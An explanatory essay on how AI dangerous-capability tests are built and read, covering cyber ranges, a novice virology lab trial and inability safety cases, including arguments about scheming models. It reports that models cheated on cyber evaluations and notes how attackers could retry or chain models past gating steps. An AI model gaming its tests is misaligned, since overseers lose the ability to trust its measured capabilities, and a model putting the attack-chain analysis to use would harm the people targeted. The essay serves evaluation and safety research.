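Two models that are equally good at narrow tasks can also differ on whole attacks. In July 2026, AISI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the leading closed ones. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which is older still. A tester who used only narrow tasks would have overestimated how well both open models could carry out an attack.

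### What a count of completed steps shows

Most models never finish a cyber range, so their completion rates are all zero. The number of steps they complete can still distinguish them, and it also shows whether a token limit is restricting a model's progress, as one did for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones.

But the published step count is an average, and very different results can produce the same average. A model that stops after step 16 in every run averages 16 steps and never takes over the network. A model that takes over the network in half its runs, completing all 32 steps, also averages 16 if it fails at the first step in the other half.

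Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps combines three complete runs with seven incomplete ones. The complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. In the runs it didn't finish, Mythos Preview therefore got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 did on average. Its main advantage was that it sometimes got past whatever stopped the other runs.

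The same figures suggest that the difficult steps come fairly late. If all 32 steps were equally hard and every run ended at its first failure, a model that finished 30% of its runs would average 18 steps overall and about 12 in its unfinished runs. Mythos Preview averaged 22 overall and 18 in its unfinished runs. It probably failed rarely in the first part of the attack and more often after that, though ten runs are too few to identify which steps were difficult.

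Counting completed steps also gives every step the same weight. The first half of the steps may take much less than half the work, and an attacker may not need all 32. Someone who wants to steal data could succeed before controlling the whole network. AISI marks the main milestones of the attack on its chart. The share of runs that reach each milestone would be more useful for a risk estimate than the average number of steps.

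A model can complete a step without showing the skill that the step was meant to test. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore need to read the transcripts of successful runs as well as failed ones.

### Where the runs stop

The test that Anterola and colleagues cite also fits the pattern of obstacles coming late. Models struggled most with moving between machines and getting data out, which normally happen after the attacker has got in.

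AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete it. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT systems it had to get through before reaching the industrial equipment, so AISI cautions against concluding that it is bad at industrial attacks. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 failed at the same stage.

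If a model never gets past the IT steps, its runs provide no evidence about its skill at the industrial ones. The newer version of Mythos Preview got through the IT systems and finished Cooling Tower in three of ten runs, so it could complete the industrial steps.

AISI could have learned more from the earlier version by starting some runs after the IT steps. Such runs matter for any threat model in which people work with the AI system, because a skilled attacker could do those steps and leave the rest to the model.

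Models can also take over from each other. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American think tank RAND, describes a model that used the progress a different model had already made on a target, which saved time and money. An attacker could therefore combine models that get stuck at different steps.

### What the ranges leave out

Both ranges are easier than a well-defended network. Nobody watches for intruders, many common security tools are missing, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The attack also begins after the intruder has gained access. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them.

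These omissions make a success less alarming but a failure more informative, because a model that can't take over an undefended network would presumably do no better against a defended one.

Recent models may have improved little at evading detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The overall success rate therefore rose from 15% to 38%, while the evasion score rose only from 51% to 52%. An attacker whose main problem is staying hidden would gain much less from Astra than the rise in the overall rate suggests.

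Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges at its highest level. Seven failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve such challenges, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to 35%.

### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive research. AISI had spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that its builders did not plant a route for the model to find.

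GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in the 11 runs it could complete, and an infrastructure problem cut short the twelfth, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had recently had the best result of any model on The Last Ones. The prediction was wrong, as any developer's judgment of the next model would have been if it had relied on Sol's failures.

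The Astra models' success rates were 100%, so the range doesn't show which steps are hard for them. The network also has no planned route, so there is no ready-made list of steps to count. AISI instead described how the models worked. They formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. To learn where runs slow down or go wrong, testers would have to identify the steps from the transcripts. This would take a lot of reading, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens over 15 hours.

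Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists what the test left out. Each machine had automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to its alerts. AISI had turned off some standard Windows defenses because they worked badly in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards.

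A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no login credentials. The test therefore skipped much of the first phase of an attack, as the earlier ranges had. AISI plans a new version with one starting position outside the network and another inside it, to test separately whether a model can get in and what it can do once inside.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's security design, cautioned that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. Irregular had found no progress on evasion in Astra, and Zero Energy tested evasion only against automatic protection. A developer could still argue that a model can't stay hidden from human defenders, but so far that argument relies more on a lack of tests than on recorded failures.

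### Written tests in biology

Biology has no equivalent of a cyber range. Developers mostly use written questions, and the leading models do well on many of them. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, Astra scored about two and a half times as high as the expert virologists.

Results on laboratory troubleshooting are more mixed. Astra passed OpenAI's expert-based threshold on TroubleshootingBench but not on the open-ended ProtocolQA questions. Both tests require the model to identify what went wrong in an experiment, so a developer who used only one could rate the model above or below expert level, depending on the test.

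All three tests also give the model an expert's description of the problem. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and judge whether the model's answer makes sense. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, suggest this as one reason high scores on written tests may not lead to success in the laboratory. Their study, the 153-person trial mentioned in the first section, is the largest public test of that question.

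### Novices in a laboratory

The participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used only harmless materials. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked.

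Hong and colleagues randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet but no AI. They chose the models for their scores on written tests, including the virology test and ProtocolQA, and used versions without the filters that block dangerous requests.

The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The table shows how many people succeeded. Most of the rates for single tasks were calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

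| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference.

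Multiplying the internet group's success rates on the three core tasks predicts that 1.2% would complete the sequence, but 6.6% did. One reason is that some participants were better than others and succeeded at several tasks. Another is that people could attempt virus production only after keeping cells alive. A developer who tested each step on separate people and multiplied the results would have underestimated the novices' chances of completing the sequence by a factor of five.

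So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the data from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have slightly lowered the success rate, made no difference, or more than doubled it.

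That estimate applies to one task. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, completing all three would be 2.9 times as likely. In the same analysis, however, the estimated multiplier for the core sequence is only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, probably partly because the AI group did no better at assembling DNA.

### Where the help from AI ran out

Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks after pipetting into smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all except the final step of assembling DNA. With AI, more people started the tasks and got further, but few finished them.

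The models' advice was also worst for DNA assembly. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, participants needed the models to analyze sequences and recommend materials, and the models often got both wrong. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but both groups requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

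This complicates the dispute over whether hands-on skill is the main barrier for novices. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which requires sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye, skills that people normally learn from a mentor. Far fewer assembled DNA, even though part of that task is analysis that people can do at a computer. Newer models may be better at this analysis, so the trial's result could become outdated sooner for DNA assembly than for the physical tasks.

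Specialists underestimated how difficult the tasks would be. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would succeed at assembling DNA and 42% at producing a virus, but the actual rates were 18% and 12%. In a survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, about five times the actual figure. Threat models often rely on specialists to identify the steps where novices would fail, and these errors suggest that such estimates can be far off even for standard laboratory work.

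The participants may also have got less from the models than more skilled users would have. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. However, people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in text.

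The trial also left out whole stages of a real project. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous process. The researchers say the results are unsuitable for estimating the worst case, partly because models have improved since the summer of 2025.

### Scoring by critical errors

Laboratory trials are slow, so developers also ask people to write a plan or protocol with a model's help, and have experts grade it. An average quality mark, like an average over the steps of a chain, can be high even when one mistake would make the whole plan fail. A plan with such a mistake could earn 95%, while a sketchier plan that earns 70% might work. Graders can avoid this problem by counting these mistakes, called critical errors.

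If critical errors occur independently, the share of plans with none is e^(−m), where m is the average number of critical errors per plan. The last column of the table is for a user who notices and corrects half of the errors.

| Average critical errors per plan | Plans with none | Plans with none after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 2 | 14% | 37% |
| 1 | 37% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 78% |

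Reducing the average number of critical errors per plan from four to two makes a plan with no critical errors about seven times as likely. An expert who can correct half of the errors gets the same benefit from a model that averages four as a novice gets from one that averages two. Developers should therefore report how many plans had no critical errors and state who would be using them.

The DNA task in the novice trial shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Hong and colleagues set two standards: a lenient one that required one of the two products and allowed a few errors, and a strict one that required both products with no errors that counted.

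| Standard | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 18 (24%) | 22 (29%) |
| Strict | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) |

The AI group did better by the lenient standard and worse by the strict one. Of the people who met the lenient standard, 78% of the internet group also met the strict one, compared with 55% of the AI group. With 40 people in total, this could be chance. It would also fit with the models helping people produce something but leaving mistakes in it.

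### What each field can test

Testers can run most of a cyberattack from start to finish, as often as they can afford. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so its 12 runs cost roughly $2,000. AISI can repeat the test whenever a new model appears, and change one condition at a time to see which step causes a failure.

The novice trial took up to 156 hours of each participant's time and produced nine completions. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as the trial had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% completion rate. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released more capable models.

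But the trial measured how much a model helps a person, which the cyber ranges don't measure. AISI tested the models working alone on Zero Energy. Measuring how much they would help a human attacker would require a cyber trial with human participants, including a group without AI.

Biology testers could get more use out of their laboratory trials by separating the computer work in a step from the work done by hand. In the novice trial, models often gave wrong advice about sequences and materials. A tester can turn such a mistake into a harmless written task and give it to each new model within days. If newer models stop making the mistake, the old trial no longer supports an inability argument about that step, and researchers would know which part of the laboratory work to test again.

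## Does failing the hardest tasks rule out danger?

The inability argument has four premises and a conclusion:

- The harm requires a particular capability from the model.
- The test tasks are no harder than what the harm requires.
- The testers got the model's best performance.
- The model failed the tasks.
- Therefore the model lacks the capability.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, because a model with the capability would have passed. But the hardest tasks are a poor basis for this argument. A model that fails tasks harder than the harm requires may still be able to cause the harm.

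Suppose a model with the capability would fail an easy test 5% of the time and a hard one 70% of the time. A model without it would fail the easy test 60% of the time and the hard one 99% of the time. A tester starts by assuming the model is equally likely to have or lack the capability. The table gives the tester's confidence after one result.

| Test | After a failure, that the model lacks the capability | After a pass, that the model has it |
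|---|---|---|
| Easy | 92% | 70% |
| Hard | 59% | 97% |

With these illustrative numbers, failing the hard test barely changes the tester's mind. Easy tests are better than hard ones for ruling a capability out, but worse for ruling one in.

### The 2024 template

Developers can make an inability argument as part of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (October 2024) sketched one based on capability limits that a model must not cross. A month later, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues worked out the first full version, for cyberattacks, in *Safety case template for frontier AI*.

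They start from the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and break it into parts that evaluators can test. In their main example, the model must not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. Evaluators give the model two sets of hacking-competition tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Ideally, they set the pass marks by measuring how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search. The developer then has to show that the tasks predict real-world skill, that the model's help doesn't bring non-experts up to apprentice level, and that the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed.

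Goemans and colleagues start with the "easiest" attacks, those that need the least skill. If a model can't help with these, they argue, it is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This assumes that a model that fails easy tasks will also fail harder ones, as on a Guttman scale. Codex's scattered successes on BountyBench suggest that this isn't always true, so developers should test some harder attacks too.

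The argument doesn't cover new kinds of attack, because nobody can write test tasks for them in advance. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers watch for such attacks after release and take the model offline if necessary. Developers can't take a model offline once its weights are published, because people keep their copies.

The template also lists defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. Testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly on. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the developer's list of attacks may be incomplete. A state may have better data for fine-tuning the model than the testers had. To allow for weak elicitation, Goemans and colleagues suggest a cautious pass mark, so that a model that improves somewhat after release still falls short of the dangerous level.

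### What later work added

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, asked how sure a developer could be of the template's conclusion. They took a fragment of the argument with seven parts, all of which must be true. To be 95% sure of the whole fragment, a developer would have to be 99.3% sure of each part. A developer who was 90% sure of each part would be only 48% sure of the whole, if the doubts are independent. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim could help, but a test with a few dozen items can rarely support 99.3% confidence by itself.

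*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct inability arguments from indirect ones. A direct argument shows that the model fails at the dangerous action, while an indirect one shows that it lacks a skill the developer assumes the action requires. An argument that the model fails at a gating step is therefore indirect. Testing one skill is often cheaper and safer than testing the whole action, but the argument fails if attackers can carry out the action without that skill.

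Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro used an indirect argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and stealth at the level of the best humans to cause severe harm from inside the company. It then argued from test results that Gemini lacked them.

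Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, questioned whether severe harm requires such stealth. In one of their two examples, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024, although nobody was hiding anything. The other, a faulty software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012, is weaker because their own definition of severe harm requires losses above $1 billion.

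The reviewers also found moderate support in the test results for the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack such stealth in actual use. In actual use, for example, the model might have tools or accumulated context that it didn't have in the tests.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on DeepMind's case but relies mainly on control, meaning safeguards that would stop a capable model from causing harm. It says that many of the defeaters it lists "would be fatal for an inability argument alone", and that there are strong reasons to drop the inability part. One defeater is that an AI model might use strategies no human uses, so a comparison with human skill could understate the risk.

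Developers still use the inability argument in biology, but OpenAI can no longer use it in cybersecurity, where its strongest models meet the Critical threshold.

### Why a failure can still be good evidence

Reliable failure at a well-chosen gating step is much stronger evidence that a model is not dangerous than a low average score is. In the earlier comparison of Models E and F, the model with the lower average helped the novice far more, because it was better at the step where the novice usually failed.

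Developers who find the gating step also know which skill to retest in each new model. If they track only the average score, they could miss a model learning that skill, because the average can stay low.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues want every safety case to state what observed behavior would invalidate it. They consider this especially important because developers cite the absence of certain skills as evidence of safety while deliberately improving many of those skills. One example is situational awareness, which makes a model more useful.

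### Tests that are too hard or measure the wrong step

A model that fails a test harder than the harm requires may still be able to cause the harm. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy didn't show that weakly defended companies were safe from it, since it had done very well on The Last Ones, AISI's easier network.

A developer can address this problem by including tasks at the lowest difficulty at which the harm is possible. But models have often already passed those tasks. The leading models outscore expert virologists on SecureBio's virology test, so a developer can't use that test to rule out expert-level troubleshooting. As models pass the easier tests, developers have to cite failures on harder ones, which are weaker evidence that a model can't cause the harm, so the argument can weaken even if the list of failed tasks stays long.

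A test can also have the right difficulty but measure a step that attackers can avoid. Irregular's sets of minimum capabilities partly solve this problem, if the list of sets is complete. Outside review helps because reviewers have less reason than the developer to pick steps that the model does badly on.

### Attackers can retry

A model that usually fails can still be useful to an attacker who needs only one success. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

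1 − (1 − p)^k

An attacker with a 5% success rate per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts. The last column of the table shows how many runs a tester needs, with no successes, to conclude with 95% confidence that the attacker's overall chance of success is below 10%.

| Attempts the attacker can make | Chance at 5% per attempt | Chance at 1% per attempt | Failed runs the tester needs |
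|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 29 |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 285 |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | about 1,420 |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 87% | about 5,690 |

The tester needs about 28 failed runs for every attempt the attacker can make. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168. At that price, 1,420 runs on a single task would cost about $240,000.

Retrying works only when the attacker can tolerate failures and recognize a success. A hacker often knows at once whether an exploit has worked. A novice who gets 50 different laboratory protocols from a model may have no way to tell which two or three would work, and trying each one could take weeks. If the model always makes the same mistake, more attempts don't help.

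Getting caught also limits the number of attempts. Suppose each failed attempt has a 10% chance of exposing the attacker. A model that succeeds 5% of the time then gives the attacker at most a 34% chance of succeeding before getting caught, no matter how many attempts they plan. If the chance of exposure is 50%, their chance of success falls below 10%. These are good reasons for a developer to worry less about a 5% success rate, but the safety argument then depends on defenders catching the attacker as well as on the model's inability.

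### How quickly hard tasks fall

An inability argument also stops holding as models improve. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on its 50 research-level problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

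Corrections explain little of this change, since Epoch left about 31 of the original 50 problems as they were. The best model in July 2025 could have solved at most two or three of those 31, and Astra could have failed at most one. AI may improve unusually fast in mathematics, since developers can check many answers automatically. But AISI's expert-level cyber tasks also went from unsolved to mostly solved in about a year.

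Even a steady trend can make a rare success common. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' cyber time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, which would make it about six times as long after a year. On the logistic curve METR uses, the success rate on a task that models now solve 2% of the time would then rise to about 11% if k, the steepness of the curve, is 1, and to about 41% if k is 2.

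This limits how long a failure remains good evidence, but it doesn't make the original conclusion wrong. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to predict how a model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. For models with published weights, they ask for a forecast of 12 to 24 months, because the developer can't withdraw the model if the forecast is wrong.

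### Would harder tests help?

Conversely, passing an easy test is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. A model may answer textbook questions about viruses but be unable to fix a failed experiment. Even if it can fix an expert's experiment, it may not help a novice who doesn't know what to ask. Each time a model passes, skeptics can reasonably point to something the test left out, and developers write a harder one. Models might eventually pass every existing test, and decision-makers might still consider the evidence too weak to justify costly precautions.

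One proposal starts from the most convincing test possible. Researchers would give novices money and a basic laboratory, and ask them to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, including finding a protocol and buying the equipment. Half would have an AI system and half would have only the internet. Developers and governments would agree beforehand on what result would justify strict measures. Hong and colleagues' trial was a step in this direction, though it covered less of the process.

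Such a trial would be hard but close to the actual harm, so success and failure would both be informative. Making test questions more obscure would also make a test harder, but it would make failures less informative. Developers who need evidence for an inability argument should choose tasks for their closeness to the harm, not for their difficulty alone.

High success rates in both groups would be alarming for a different reason. They would mean that novices could already do the work without AI, so restricting AI models would do little to reduce that danger.

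### What outsiders would need to see

To check an inability argument, outsiders need the model's result on each item, some measure of the item's difficulty, data on how people did on it, and a record of whether the model refused. They can then look for failures on easy items, separate refusals from errors, and see whether the failures cluster at one step.

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose for chemical and biological tests, covers part of this. The table compares what outsiders need with what STREAM requires for full credit.

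| Needed to check the argument | What STREAM requires |
|---|---|
| Result on each item | Summary scores with a measure of uncertainty; the full distribution is optional |
| Difficulty of each item | One example item, with a statement of whether its difficulty is typical |
| Human results on each item | Overall human scores, and who took the test under what conditions |
| Refusals on each item | The extent to which refusals affected the results, if they did |
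| The step each item tests | The capability and threat model that the whole test addresses |

A developer could thus meet every requirement without showing which items the model failed. STREAM does ask developers to fix their "rule in" and "rule out" scores in advance and to state what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion, which would make inability arguments easier to check.

Developers' reports from before the standard lacked much of this information. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They had helped write STREAM, but they let the companies comment on their assessments. All three reports failed the same seven of the 23 criteria, including those for an example question, full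 details of elicitation, and the evidence that would have changed the conclusion.

Some omissions made the scores hard to interpret. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice version of SecureBio's virology test. When SecureBio used its harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, an improvement the easier version had not shown. Google DeepMind gave no human scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Reed and colleagues added these scores, they found that the model beat human experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

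Newer system cards give more detail in places, such as Anthropic's difficulty bands for Cybench and OpenAI's two ways of counting refusals. But totals like OpenAI's can't show whether the refused questions were the ones most relevant to the threat model.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should report results from both before and after they add safeguards. It responds to the objection that one set is enough because either inability or reliable refusal would make the model safe. Developers need to know before a model becomes dangerous whether their safeguards work, and they need to know how bad things could get if the safeguards fail.

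### The risks of publishing items and results

Publishing test questions can spread hazardous information and let the questions leak into the training data of later models. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend keeping live questions private and publishing how the test was written, checked and scored. In their formal model, revealing questions makes a test less valid, while openness about procedures makes it more valid. They assume both effects rather than measuring them, so the model clarifies the tradeoff but doesn't show how large either one is.

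A developer could publish the results for each item without publishing the questions. A table could list each question's code number, difficulty band and human pass rate, and whether the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or refused. That would be enough to check for surprising failures on easy items.

Labels showing which step each item tests are more sensitive. A public table showing which model is best at each step of making a weapon would help an attacker choose a model. For hazardous subjects, developers should give these labels only to trusted reviewers. STREAM permits withholding sensitive details if an independent body, such as AISI, sees them and confirms the relevant claim in the published report. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues would also have the developer tell readers that the withheld evidence exists and what part it plays in the argument.

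Outside review takes time that developers may not want to allow. The six reviewers of DeepMind's case spent about four person-months on one round, with little access to the company. Even then, they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research.
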